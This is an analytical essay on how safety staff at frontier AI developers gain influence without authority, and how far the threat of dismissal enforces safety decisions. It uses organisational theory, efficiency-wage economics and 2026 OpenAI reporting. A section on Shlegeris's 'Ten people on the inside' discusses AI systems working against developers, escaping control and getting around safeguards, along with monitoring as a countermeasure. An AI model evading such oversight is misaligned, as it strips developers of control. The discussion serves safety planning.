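Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company for two decades, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. Walsh and Brady's *Chester Barnard revisited* quotes his surprise at "how generally orders are disobeyed", even in the best organisations.

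Barnard thought organisations work partly because employees have a "zone of indifference", a range of orders they follow without question. He also thought informal ties among colleagues secured cooperation that rank could not. But he warned executives about orders that seem to conflict with the organisation's main purpose, especially as staff know it from past practice. Unless the executive explains why the conflict is only apparent, staff will probably ignore the order or carry it out inadequately.

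Herbert Simon made Barnard's idea more exact. In a 1951 passage that Aghion and Tirole quote, a worker accepts a boss's authority when she lets him choose what she will do. She will generally let him choose only from a limited set of actions, her "area of acceptance", which can include work she dislikes but is willing to do as part of her job. Barnard's word "indifference" suggests a narrower set, limited to orders she doesn't mind enough to question.

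An order to delay a launch by three weeks and train the model to refuse dangerous requests more often may hardly matter to an employee in the accounts department, so it falls within what Barnard called her zone of indifference. A capability engineer with unvested shares and another project waiting does care, so the order falls outside hers. It is probably still within what Simon called her area of acceptance, because she knew when she took the job that managers would set her tasks and dates. Simon's concept is the better guide to whether she will do the retraining, but Barnard's is more useful for predicting how well she will do it.

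Barnard's point about past practice also applies to safety delays. OpenAI's mission gives an executive a good argument for delaying a launch, but its staff also expect the company to do what it usually does, which is release models. An executive may therefore need to explain a first safety delay more carefully than later ones.

OpenAI's stated reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of such an explanation. Tom Duff Gordon, who heads its policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told British MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not progressed enough with alignment, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. The reason is specific and fits the mission. But he was defending the company to politicians, so his statement is better evidence of OpenAI's public reasoning than of how willingly its engineers accepted the decision. Keeping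 a model off the market also takes far less cooperation from engineers than improving its alignment does.

Most OpenAI employees rejected the board's decision to dismiss Altman in November 2023. About 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Several people who worked on safety or governance appear not to have signed, so acceptance of the decision varied within the company. Later reporting detailed how Altman had allegedly misled the directors, but it came too late to serve as the explanation Barnard recommended.

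Barnard came to think that his book had overemphasized authority. He wrote in a 1956 letter that authority arises mainly from people's acceptance of responsibility, and that their responsibility can be much greater than any authority they receive. *Barnard's Regret* develops this idea by replacing self-interested indifference with ethical acceptance. An engineer who feels responsible for a dangerous training run might stop it more carefully than her instructions require, and she might also resist an order to start it.

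### The Deployment Safety Board dispute

When OpenAI was developing and releasing the first versions of GPT-4, it and Microsoft jointly ran a Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. In 2026, witnesses in Musk's lawsuit against Altman raised questions about whether Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 before the board reviewed it, and whether Altman had falsely claimed that another model was exempt from review.

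Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who worked on safety, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think this version posed a huge risk, but she thought OpenAI needed to set strong precedents while the technology was still becoming more powerful.

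Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyers had called Campbell as a witness. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI. Her answer weakens any suggestion that Musk would have been more careful, but it doesn't contradict what she said about India. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, noted that Microsoft's lawyers kept asking witnesses to confirm that Microsoft was absent from the events they described. Those questions distanced Microsoft from OpenAI's internal quarrels but didn't address a claim about Microsoft's own search engine.

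If Campbell is right, Microsoft could give users access to a model first and leave the board to object afterwards. Aghion and Tirole analyse a similar arrangement, in which a subordinate can start a project without approval and the superior can stop it later, but loses something by doing so. The superior steps in only if she would lose more by letting the project continue. A low-risk test in one country would rarely be worth reversing, so the board would tend to let it stand, and the next team would have less reason to wait for a review. This is a good argument for Campbell's concern about precedent.

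The other allegation came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In a recorded deposition, she said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new GPT model did not need to go through the board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Her answer does not establish that the model was released without a review.

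OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk did have a reason to look for damaging evidence, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that his lawyers used Murati's testimony to attack Altman's credibility. But Murati also accused Musk of "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives, so she was hardly speaking for him. She described her criticism of Altman as entirely about management. Musk's motive for suing is a weak reason to disbelieve sworn testimony in which she criticised both men.

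Fortune (2026) reported that the jury also heard from Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. Toner said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, and compared making AI models to alchemy. If the early methods were as weak as that suggests, a model could go through the board's process properly and still reach customers without anyone understanding its risks.

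In Aghion and Tirole's model, information passes up to the superior, but Murati described a chief executive passing a false statement down to an officer who would have to carry out the launch. The statement was easy to check, and she testified that she went to Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. A more junior employee might have believed the chief executive that the lawyers had approved, and skipped the review.

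## What safety staff can achieve without authority

When Mira Murati doubted that a model was exempt from review, she could ask Jason Kwon directly. Most safety staff rank lower and have no veto. They depend on informal influence, which means changing decisions they have no right to make. For example, an evaluator might persuade a launch manager to wait a week, or an engineer might write a monitoring tool so convenient that other teams install it without being ordered to.

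Aghion and Tirole's model explains some of this influence, because a superior who knows too little approves what an informed subordinate proposes. But the model leaves out managers who agree with the people raising concerns and still do nothing. Researchers who interviewed technology workers found that this happened often, because acting would have taken time or money from a launch.

### What studies of technology workers found

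Much of this research is about "AI ethics" or "responsible AI" staff, who deal with harms such as bias and loss of privacy rather than catastrophes. Their position is similar to that of safety staff, because their job too is to find problems in products that other people want to release.

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) examines the work of company staff it calls "ethics owners". It draws on the researchers' fieldwork in the industry and interviews with 17 people from established companies with more than 1,000 employees. Nearly all the interviewees said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. Companies tended to take up ethics only once they were confident of surviving, and by then they mostly discussed how to avoid losses. One interviewee said that ethics "never makes you money" but can save a lot of it. The paper concludes that the industry's older commitments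 to meritocracy, technological fixes and markets could absorb its commitment to ethics.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews in late 2019 with 26 practitioners at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. Fourteen did their responsible-AI work alone, and 11 did it voluntarily, on top of their official jobs. Their companies mostly acted after bad press or pressure from regulators. Until then, individuals had to notice the problems and find someone willing to fix them.

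In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) examined why friendly colleagues didn't act. They interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Product teams were generally agreeable, but the companies organised power around product launches, rewarded people for hitting metrics, and reshuffled teams so often that working relationships broke down. The ethics workers became "ethics entrepreneurs", the paper's term, who had to win support one colleague at a time. The researchers also asked ten product managers at large firms whether they had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company, and only one of the six who replied had.

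Engineers outside ethics teams have similar difficulties. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) is based on 115 survey responses collected between May and August 2022 and interviews with 21 of the respondents. Even engineers with considerable bargaining power often could not get their concerns resolved. The outcome depended a lot on how far a concern challenged the company's goals. One engineer reported a fault in a safety simulation for construction cranes, and his company launched a big investigation that traced it to a data-entry error. Another, at a payday lender, thought it pointless to raise his concern because he would in effect have been asking the founders to close the business.

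A safety engineer's request can fall anywhere between these two cases. Repairing a broken filter is like fixing the crane simulation, while halting the company's best model for an unknown time is much closer to asking the lender to stop lending. If the pattern holds at frontier developers, safety staff should be able to use informal influence to get many faults repaired, but rarely to stop a launch.

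None of the four studies set out to examine frontier AI developers, and all of them depend heavily on workers who agreed to talk rather than on company records. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Widder and colleagues recruited people who had ethical concerns, so their results can't show how common such concerns are. In a 2024 survey of 421 software developers, more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), but the survey covered software developers in general, not frontier AI staff specifically.

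All four studies had also appeared by mid-2023, before OpenAI and Anthropic grew to their present size. Safety staff there may find it easier to influence decisions, because their leaders talk openly about catastrophe and some colleagues joined out of concern about it. The studies are therefore better evidence of how informal influence works than of how often it succeeds today.

### Getting a change adopted

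Ethics workers describe their concerns in terms of whatever the company already measures, because a manager whose promotion depends on monthly users will listen more readily to a warning about monthly users. Kate, a pseudonymous interviewee in Ali and colleagues' study, rarely says "fairness" or "ethics" at work and tells product teams that she is there to help them make a better product. A researcher in Widder and colleagues' study worried that face-identification software would lead to surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too small to build it, and got them to switch to an easier system that only checks whether two pictures show the same person, without having to persuade anyone about surveillance.

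This approach fails when the harm doesn't show up in the company's numbers. James, another of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, worked at a company that made its money from user engagement. He had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw evidence that strong. Such proof would be even harder to find for a rare catastrophe, because a dangerous model can sell well until something goes wrong.

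Safety staff can instead introduce a metric of their own, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, but then they need to know what score is good enough. When one ethics worker recommended tools for testing fairness, engineers asked him whether the threshold was 80% or 85%, and such questions often had no clear answer. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than missing ones. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, adds that relying on numbers can marginalise what people know from experience. For example, an evaluator at a frontier developer might feel uneasy after reading a model's transcripts but have no score to support that concern.

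Staff who run a mandatory step in every launch don't have to argue for a role in it. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of each project and sent sensitive cases to a committee for approval. Most worked at companies that did neither. A director at one large company bristled when the researchers asked whether he had ever consulted its fairness team. He said that small teams could not audit every product and that launches already had reviews and metrics. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

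OpenAI requires tests and reports before a launch, which gives its safety staff a formal role in the process. The role also brings informal influence, since the people who prepare the report can question the launch team and choose which problems to emphasise. How much they can change depends on how early they are involved. Ethics workers often saw a product only after the model had been trained and shortly before the deadline, when there was little time to correct anything. A required step is also useless if someone can declare a product exempt, as Altman allegedly did with the Deployment Safety Board's review.

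A senior sponsor can give some authority to safety staff who have none. Dave, who worked on trust and safety, used to find out who had the most influence on a product team, so that the right people were in the room when he presented his results. Several of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees said that their concerns were heard because they were senior themselves. But Morgan, a former ethics worker at a large company, said that when her team got in the way of a launch, sometimes no vice president would defend it, because people at the top had no incentive to help.

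Safety staff also lose sponsors to turnover. James had three bosses during a three-month internship and lost access to what earlier teams had learned. OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team after the team's leaders left.

Some ethics workers concentrate on making a measure easy for others to adopt, for example by automating a test so that a product team can run it with little effort. They also have to avoid taking too much of their colleagues' time or trying their patience. Ayesha, who had worked at several technology companies, said she was supposed to message engineers about problems but could not message them too much. Even a modest request can be refused. An engineer in Widder and colleagues' study objected to an app that tracked workers' locations on their personal phones, and proposed switching the tracking off whenever they left the work site. His manager agreed about the privacy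 problem but rejected the fix as too much work.

Keeping measures easy for teams to adopt also limits what safety staff can propose. Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees recalled a case in which the right solution was not to use AI for a feature. Safety staff can't achieve that by offering a convenient tool to a team that wants to ship the feature.

Staff can also threaten embarrassment. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees would ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. One sent screenshots of an algorithm's bad results to important colleagues. This method works only on managers who think exposure is likely and would be worse than a late launch.

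Developers respond more readily to an embarrassing incident than to a warning of one. Two OpenAI employees say they had warned about monitoring, but the company paused training only after the Hugging Face break-in. Those warnings may have made the later response quicker or better, but they did not prevent the break-in.

Staff who ask what a journalist might discover can also sound as if they are offering to tell one. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his company, but he left because he expected to be the person who would see a problem and have to blow the whistle, and he had no protection. Ali and colleagues found that companies leave individuals to bear this sort of risk. Promotions depended on launches and metrics, so workers who slowed a product could damage their own careers. People from marginalised backgrounds often felt more pressure to speak up and suffered more for doing so.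 Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher whose departure from Google made headlines.

Some engineers give up on persuasion. One of Widder and colleagues' respondents worked for an employer that wanted a way around spam filters, and deliberately built one that worked poorly. This may have reduced the spam some people received, but it didn't teach the employer why the project was wrong. Another engineer objected when a client wanted software that could wrongly deny people flood insurance. He quit after his manager threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work.

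People who did this work wanted stronger powers. Rakova and colleagues held a workshop for people from companies, universities, government and civil society, and several groups recommended a veto over AI systems that people at many levels could use, from ordinary employees to directors. They wanted a decision to stop work to be final. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

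### Ten people in a hurried company

Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their developers. In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), he asked what ten employees could do at a company that was racing to build powerful AI and did not take seriously the danger of losing control of it. The company would occasionally mention AI risk but do little about it. He found this scenario "scarily plausible" and thought that too much safety planning assumed a careful developer with a comfortable lead.

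He says a careful developer might aim for less than a 1% chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of use, and less than 5% even if a model tries fairly hard to get around the safeguards. The ten employees can't hold their company to anything close to that standard. They can gather evidence of danger to persuade others, add safeguards that make an escape less likely, and do alignment research. In the best case, the research would produce a model trustworthy enough to take over some of the work.

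Shlegeris imagines a company where people who want to do something can mostly go ahead and do it. The ten safety staff still have little influence, and they are secure only while firing them would be more trouble than tolerating them. Their measures must therefore use few resources, and he sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's computing power. The measures must also demand very little of other teams, who would otherwise get them removed. He favours techniques that the safety team can make elaborate without asking anyone else to learn them.

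The ten employees would also need outside help. Shlegeris thinks that if one careless company is ahead of all the others, its more responsible rivals should perhaps concentrate on safety research the leader could adopt, rather than on the risks from their own weaker models. Outsiders could do much of the slow research in advance and leave the employees to implement it.

Researchers who debated the proposal disagreed about whether the ten employees would get 3% of the company's computing power. If a company with 1,000 researchers divided its computing power by headcount, ten of them might get 1%. The argument for 3% was that managers would give extra to some safety work, such as monitoring how employees use a model, because it is so obviously reasonable. One sceptic thought 0.3% more likely, since the company would value the ten employees' work less than other research, but he believed they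 could do useful work even with that.

The more serious objection was that almost every useful safeguard affects other people's work. Large companies run complicated systems under many constraints, and even finding out how a system works means interrupting the people who run it. The sceptic made an exception for monitoring that checks records of a model's activity afterwards, without delaying anything. A defender of the proposal replied that the sceptic was generalising from Google, whose systems are unusually complicated. Both sides agreed that the ten would need more political skill than ten randomly chosen safety researchers are likely to have.

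A company could make its safety staff's job harder without firing them. It might keep teams from sharing information, or stop hiring people who worry about AI risk because it sees them as troublemakers. If AI systems took over most of the research, a small trusted group could run the most dangerous project without the safety staff knowing. A careless company also has good reason to stop its employees from publishing evidence that its models are dangerous.

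OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some support to the sceptic. Monitoring was the most promising of the measures in the debate that were thought to need few resources, yet the two employees who reportedly asked for more of it did not get it. Ten employees without authority could hardly have imposed the monitoring that the company later described, because it uses a lot of computing power and its alarms can lead staff to pause other people's work.

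Shlegeris's argument still holds for measures that also improve the product. A filter that catches attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules is useful to customers too, so a hurried company might adopt it willingly. For other measures, the ten may have to prepare a working version and wait until an incident makes executives want it.

### Whether safety work always gives way

Some critics think that safety work influences a frontier developer only when it doesn't seriously conflict with building more capable models. When it does, they expect the company to weaken or drop it. They think this can happen even if the safety staff and executives are sincere, because people will find reasons why each compromise was responsible, and those who can't will leave.

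Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, from autumn 2024, gives an economic reason to expect this, arguing that new models need so much capital, on the order of $100 billion, that developers have to look like normal companies to investors. Anthropic's spending commitments have since made that sum look modest. The article cites OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power for superalignment, which it thought rising investment and competition had made impossible to keep. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause, with competition as the reason, also fits the critics' view.

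OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fits the critics' view less well. The company stopped some of its training for two weeks and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and both decisions delayed its most valuable work. OpenAI may have been protecting itself from lawsuits and regulators, as critics could argue, but if every precaution that delays a company's work counts as hidden self-interest, no evidence could count against their view. The view would be more useful if it predicted how much delay a company will accept before it gives up on a safeguard. Executives made both decisions, so neither shows much about what staff without authority can achieve.

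Some people who do safety work inside the companies reply that the conflict is narrower than the critics suppose. In their view, capability staff hate it when a safety review delays their release, but mind much less if safety research takes 5% of the computing power, because that slows them by far less than 5%. They mind even less if a safety team does good work without getting in their way. Safety staff can therefore ask for computing power and salaries, which help them a great deal, without asking to delay releases. The company gets some good publicity in return. These people also say that an employee can disagree with the company without inventing excuses for it, though they advise anyone who is easily swayed by colleagues to work elsewhere.

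Critics reply that a safety team that never delays a release mainly gives the company good publicity. But the research may be valuable even if the company funds it for the wrong reasons. A method for detecting deception in AI models, for example, would be just as useful to other developers. Interconnects makes a related case for staying, arguing that making a widely used system safer does more good than building a perfectly safe one that nobody uses. It warns that those who stay must accept that they matter less inside the company than they once did.

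The bargain helps much less when safety staff want a halt, because time is what capability staff least want to give up. Safety staff who have agreed not to touch the schedule can't easily ask for three months when they find something alarming. But they can still make a problem harder for executives to overlook. Because someone had measured how often GPT-6.1 Astra refused requests, OpenAI could cite too few refusals as a reason for shelving it.

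## How far the threat of dismissal secures compliance

Unlike their safety staff, the executives who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra could dismiss people who ignored them. This power seems to let executives enforce any safety decision they like. If a chief executive orders a halt, an engineer who keeps his training run going could lose his job that evening, and few people would risk that for one run.

This simple argument has five premises:

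1. The company notices when someone breaches a safety decision.
2. Losing the job would hurt that person.
3. The company can find a replacement.
4. Colleagues will not leave in sympathy.
5. Obedience is enough, so the decision works even if nobody adds judgement or initiative.

An employee has little reason to fear dismissal if nobody would notice his disobedience, or if he would be just as well off elsewhere. An executive may not dare to fire him if she can't replace him or if his colleagues would leave too. And if carrying out a decision takes careful thought, employees can all obey and still do it badly.

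### The no-shirking condition

In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) tried to explain unemployment by working out how much a job must pay before the threat of losing it keeps workers from slacking. An engineer who would rather ignore a safety decision is in a similar position, if we read "effort" in their model as the cost of complying.

His choice depends on four numbers:

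- c is what complying costs him in a year, in dollars. It could include a smaller bonus, tedious extra tests or a delay to work he cares about.
- r is his discount rate, which measures how much less he values money that arrives later.
- b is the yearly rate at which employees leave for ordinary reasons.
- q is the yearly rate at which the company catches an employee who is breaching the decision.

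He complies only if his pay exceeds his outside option (what he could expect from leaving, as a yearly sum) by at least

c(r + b + q)/q

Breaching the decision saves him c a year but risks a job that pays a premium, P, over his outside option. If he breaches, he collects P until he leaves or the company catches him, and that stream is worth P/(r + b + q) today. He complies if q times this value is at least c, and rearranging gives the condition.

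Suppose complying costs an employee $100,000 a year, r is 0.05, and b is 0.15, meaning about one employee in seven leaves each year. The premium then depends on how often the company catches people who don't comply.

| q, per year | Average time before the company catches him | Premium needed | Part of the premium above c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | $110,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.2 | 5 years | $200,000 | $100,000 |
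| 0.05 | 20 years | $500,000 | $400,000 |

Even if detection were perfect, the premium would have to be $100,000, because for less he would rather leave than comply. Anything above that amount is meant to make dismissal costly to him, and when detection is poor, this excess makes up most of the premium.

Employees who plan to leave are harder to deter because, as Shapiro and Stiglitz put it, someone who will have to leave anyway "might as well cheat on the firm". If an employee expects to go within about a year, so that b is 1, the premium at q = 0.2 rises from $200,000 to $625,000.

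There is some evidence that the basic mechanism works. Acemoglu (2024), in *Efficiency Wages*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, describes a 1991 study of a carmaker that paid the same wage at all its plants under a union agreement. That wage was higher relative to other local pay in some areas than in others, and plants with a larger premium had fewer disciplinary dismissals. The model predicts this, although those plants may instead have attracted more careful workers. Managers can also tell more easily whether someone is fitting car doors properly than whether he is testing an AI model properly. Shapiro and Stiglitz thought their mechanism mattered most in lower-paid, lower-skilled manual work, so it may be a weak guide to how well the threat of dismissal works on AI researchers.

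### Catching a breach

An engineer who leaves a large training run going during a halt is using thousands of chips, and anyone watching the cluster can see it. The company might catch him within hours, so q is very high and almost any premium is enough to make him comply.

Poor work is much harder to catch. Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that an employer can't tell from the results how much effort one person made, and safety work often fits that assumption. If an evaluator spends two weeks looking for dangerous behaviour and finds none, she may have been careless or the model may be sound. In the imaginary launch, the engineer whose description put her run just outside the halt may have believed what she wrote. For breaches like these, q could easily be 0.05 or lower.

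A breach may also be caught too late to prevent harm. With q at 2, it goes undetected for six months on average, and by then a dangerous model could have escaped or reached customers. The threat of dismissal therefore protects the public only if it deters the employee from committing the breach.

The threat also weakens if the company dismisses people who did comply. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, the employer never makes this mistake. If a company makes it at a rate f, the premium needed rises to c(r + b + q)/(q − f), because complying now removes only part of the risk of dismissal. With q at 0.2 and f at 0.1, the premium doubles from $200,000 to $400,000. If f equals q, no premium is enough, because employees are equally likely to lose their jobs whether or not they comply.

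Employees must therefore be able to tell what the company punishes. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed said it gave them different reasons, and Understanding AI observes that their colleagues have to wonder whether the stated reasons were the real ones. According to Financial Express, OpenAI's research leaders replied that the company is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. If employees believe this, they will think f is low. But OpenAI also said, without giving details, that it had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, so colleagues can't check whether they might do the same thing by accident.

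### What dismissal costs the employee

If another company would hire him at once for the same pay, the premium is zero and the condition fails for any positive c. Better monitoring doesn't help, because he would lose nothing by being dismissed even if his employer caught every breach on the day it happened. Shapiro and Stiglitz make this point about an economy with full employment, where every worker who loses a job immediately finds another.

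Some senior AI researchers have had another job available if they were dismissed. Mint's *Battle for AI talent heats up* reports that when the start-up Thinking Machines dismissed its co-founder Barret Zoph in January 2026, OpenAI had already spent weeks arranging to rehire him, and it took him back.

Unvested equity can make dismissal a threat again, because a new employer may not replace it. Suppose the imaginary engineer's 40,000 unvested shares, now worth $83 each, were worth $20 each when she received them. If she were dismissed and a rival matched her salary and her original grant, with new shares worth $800,000, she would still lose the $2.52 million that her old shares had gained.

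At the lowest detection rate in the table, 0.05, her expected loss from a breach is about $126,000 a year. This is more than the $100,000 she saves, so she complies. Once half her shares have vested, the expected loss falls to $63,000 and she stops complying. The company can give her new shares, but they will deter her much less until they have risen in value, because the rival can match a new grant more easily than an old gain. The rival could also pay her for everything she forfeits, which would again remove the threat.

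The threat of dismissal can also be a weak deterrent for new employees. The economists Akerlof and Katz compared deferred pay with a wage premium and found several simple cases in which paying the premium cost less than tolerating shirking early in a contract. AI companies often make new staff wait before any equity vests. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee* reported that OpenAI told its staff it would end its six-month wait. Ending the wait makes the company more attractive to recruits, but they forfeit less by leaving early.

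Deferred pay also gives the employer a reason to cheat. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that a company could falsely accuse a worker of shirking and dismiss him just before he collects it. Concern for its reputation only partly discourages the company from doing this, because job applicants can't tell which past dismissals were fair. If an employee suspects that the company will find a pretext to dismiss her before her shares vest, the shares give her less reason to comply.

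The threat of dismissal may also be weaker for employees who are already wealthy from stock sales. Early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic sold an estimated $14 billion of private shares in five years (Wilson 2026, *AI liquidity*). Someone who has sold $10 million of stock may not worry much about losing another $500,000, though Shapiro and Stiglitz's basic model treats each lost dollar as equally painful. Some people will give up the money anyway. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety two months before any of his equity there would have vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer (Mills 2026, *Scoop*).

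A dismissed employee also has to look for work and may have to move, and what he knows about one company's systems may be of little use at another. Shapiro and Stiglitz left reputation out of their model by making all workers identical, but acknowledged that the stigma of dismissal could discipline workers even when jobs are plentiful. If an employer says a researcher mishandled sensitive information, other developers could hesitate to trust him with theirs.

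An executive can't rely on the average employee's fear of dismissal to enforce a halt, because one engineer with an excellent job offer can break one that everyone else observes. This applies even at OpenAI, where stock-based pay averages about $1.5 million per employee, according to NDTV Profit, and many of the roughly 4,000 staff could probably not match that elsewhere.

### Replacements and sympathy

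In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, an employer loses nothing by firing a worker because an equally good replacement is available. Frontier developers can't count on finding one, especially for researchers with the scarcest skills. An executive who discovers a breach may decide that losing the person responsible would do more damage than overlooking it.

Acemoglu asks his students what happens if a company dismisses only some of the workers it catches. The effect is the same as catching fewer of them. If the company catches breaches at a rate of 0.2 but dismisses only one offender in four, the effective rate is 0.05 and the premium rises from $200,000 to $500,000. Better monitoring can't fully make up for this if everyone knows that the company will forgive its best engineers.

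Replacing someone may be hardest during a halt, because the person who broke the rule may also be the one who understands the model well enough to make it safe. Safety staff may be hard to replace for the same reason. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. A new employee would not have their knowledge of it.

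If colleagues resign in sympathy with a dismissed employee, the company has to replace several people over one breach. They are most likely to do this when they think the dismissal was unfair and expect others to join them, since resigning alone is a large sacrifice with little effect. At OpenAI in 2023, a threat of mass resignation helped reinstate the dismissed chief executive. But colleagues may be less willing to take risks for an engineer who ignored a halt to training, particularly if they gave up their own training runs to comply with it.

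Jasmine Wang, one of the three dismissed safety researchers, urged employees to take a stand and warned that more dismissals would follow if they did not. thezvi noted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that people still at OpenAI had not commented. They may have been afraid, accepted the company's account, or thought they knew too little to judge. An executive deciding whether to dismiss someone has to guess how colleagues will react.

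### When obedience is enough

The threat of dismissal is strongest for safety decisions that need only obedience, such as an order to stop a training run or cut off access to a model. These orders are clear, and an executive can easily check whether staff followed them. The threat may not need to be carried out often, so it may be effective even at a company that has never dismissed anyone for defying such an order.

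Other decisions need the kind of initiative that Aghion and Tirole's model describes. A company that halts a launch to find out whether its model is deceptive needs evaluators to invent tests, follow odd results and admit when they are confused. An executive can't punish an evaluator for not having an idea, because she doesn't know what idea he should have had. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, by contrast, a worker either makes the customary effort or makes none.

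Fear of dismissal can also discourage staff from raising concerns that the company needs to hear. An evaluator who worries about her job may do each required test but keep an inconvenient suspicion to herself. The dismissed researchers wrote in an open letter that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They were in a dispute with the company and could not speak for everyone who remained, and OpenAI says that it encourages criticism. But if they are right about even a few safety staff, the company may have made those staff more obedient but less willing to warn it of problems.

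### Reassignment

Instead of dismissing an engineer who resists a halt, an executive can move him to another project. Reassignment changes what he works on, whom he reports to or which decisions he takes part in. The company keeps his skill, and he can keep his salary and vesting shares.

Shapiro and Stiglitz consider dismissal and pay cuts but not reassignment. They reject pay cuts because a worker who earns less has less to lose, so he would shirk again. Reassignment avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on fear. Once the engineer has lost access to the training run, he can't restart it, however good his outside option is and whether or not he minds the move. Someone else then has to carry out the halt.

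Reassigning an engineer has costs, so it works best when the project depends least on his cooperation. His replacement may know less about the model, and he may resign if he cared more about the project than about the pay. If an executive moves a whole team, the project may be left with nobody who understands it.

Reassignment is also less visible than dismissal. A dismissed employee may talk to journalists, and colleagues notice the departure. A reassigned employee still has a job to protect and confidential information to keep, and the company can describe the move as ordinary reorganisation, which it often is. When OpenAI closed its superalignment team in 2024, it said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, according to Transformer. An outsider can't easily tell whether such a change spreads safety knowledge through a company or breaks up a group that might object.

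An executive can use the power to reassign staff for or against safety. She might take an engineer off a model for repeatedly seeking exemptions from a halt, or an evaluator for repeatedly asking for a halt. She can also leave people in their posts but deny them resources. Teams at OpenAI that did not work on large language models had to ask for computing power, and often got too little or none, according to RB.RU's *Три топ-менеджера покинули OpenAI за один день*, a Russian report that cites the Financial Times. OpenAI was concentrating its resources on ChatGPT, so this is not evidence of punishment. But a safety team treated the same way would lose influence even if nobody was dismissed.

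### Safety staff and capability staff

A halt mostly burdens capability staff. For a safety engineer who wanted the halt, c is zero or negative, and she would comply without any threat. A decision to launch mostly burdens safety staff, because the capability team is glad to carry it out, while the company may need the safety engineer to stop objecting or to sign a report she doubts.

The threat of dismissal enforces a halt mainly by frightening capability staff, and a disputed launch mainly by frightening safety staff. If safety staff are easier to frighten, executives can use the threat more easily to push a launch through than to hold one back.

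Safety staff may be more vulnerable to the threat of dismissal than capability researchers. Rival developers compete for capability researchers, while many of the other jobs in safety are at nonprofits, which can rarely match a frontier developer's equity. Dismissing a leading capability researcher may delay a company's next model, but dismissing an evaluator need not delay anything and might even speed up a launch. Safety staff may also have more chances to break a rule, because some of them have to discuss sensitive incidents with outside organisations.

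The law gives employees limited protection. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI, who says California generally protects whistleblowers who report a problem to the government or inside their company. He knows of no law that protects disclosures to a private safety organisation, and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. A researcher who works with such an organisation therefore depends on her employer to tell her what she may share.

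But many safety staff care less about money than employees in the model do. According to Transformer, Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, said he gave up equity in 2024 to be free to criticise the company. Safety staff can also embarrass an employer in ways that most capability staff can't. After OpenAI dismissed its three researchers, Congressman Greg Casar said he would send the company a demand for transparency, Nolan reported. A company that worries about regulators may hesitate to dismiss an evaluator even if it could replace her easily.

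The threat of dismissal has not silenced safety staff everywhere. When Coxon resigned and accused AI developers of gambling with people's lives, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Before OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, he wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to thezvi. His dismissal might make colleagues doubt that they have the same freedom, whether or not his criticism caused it.

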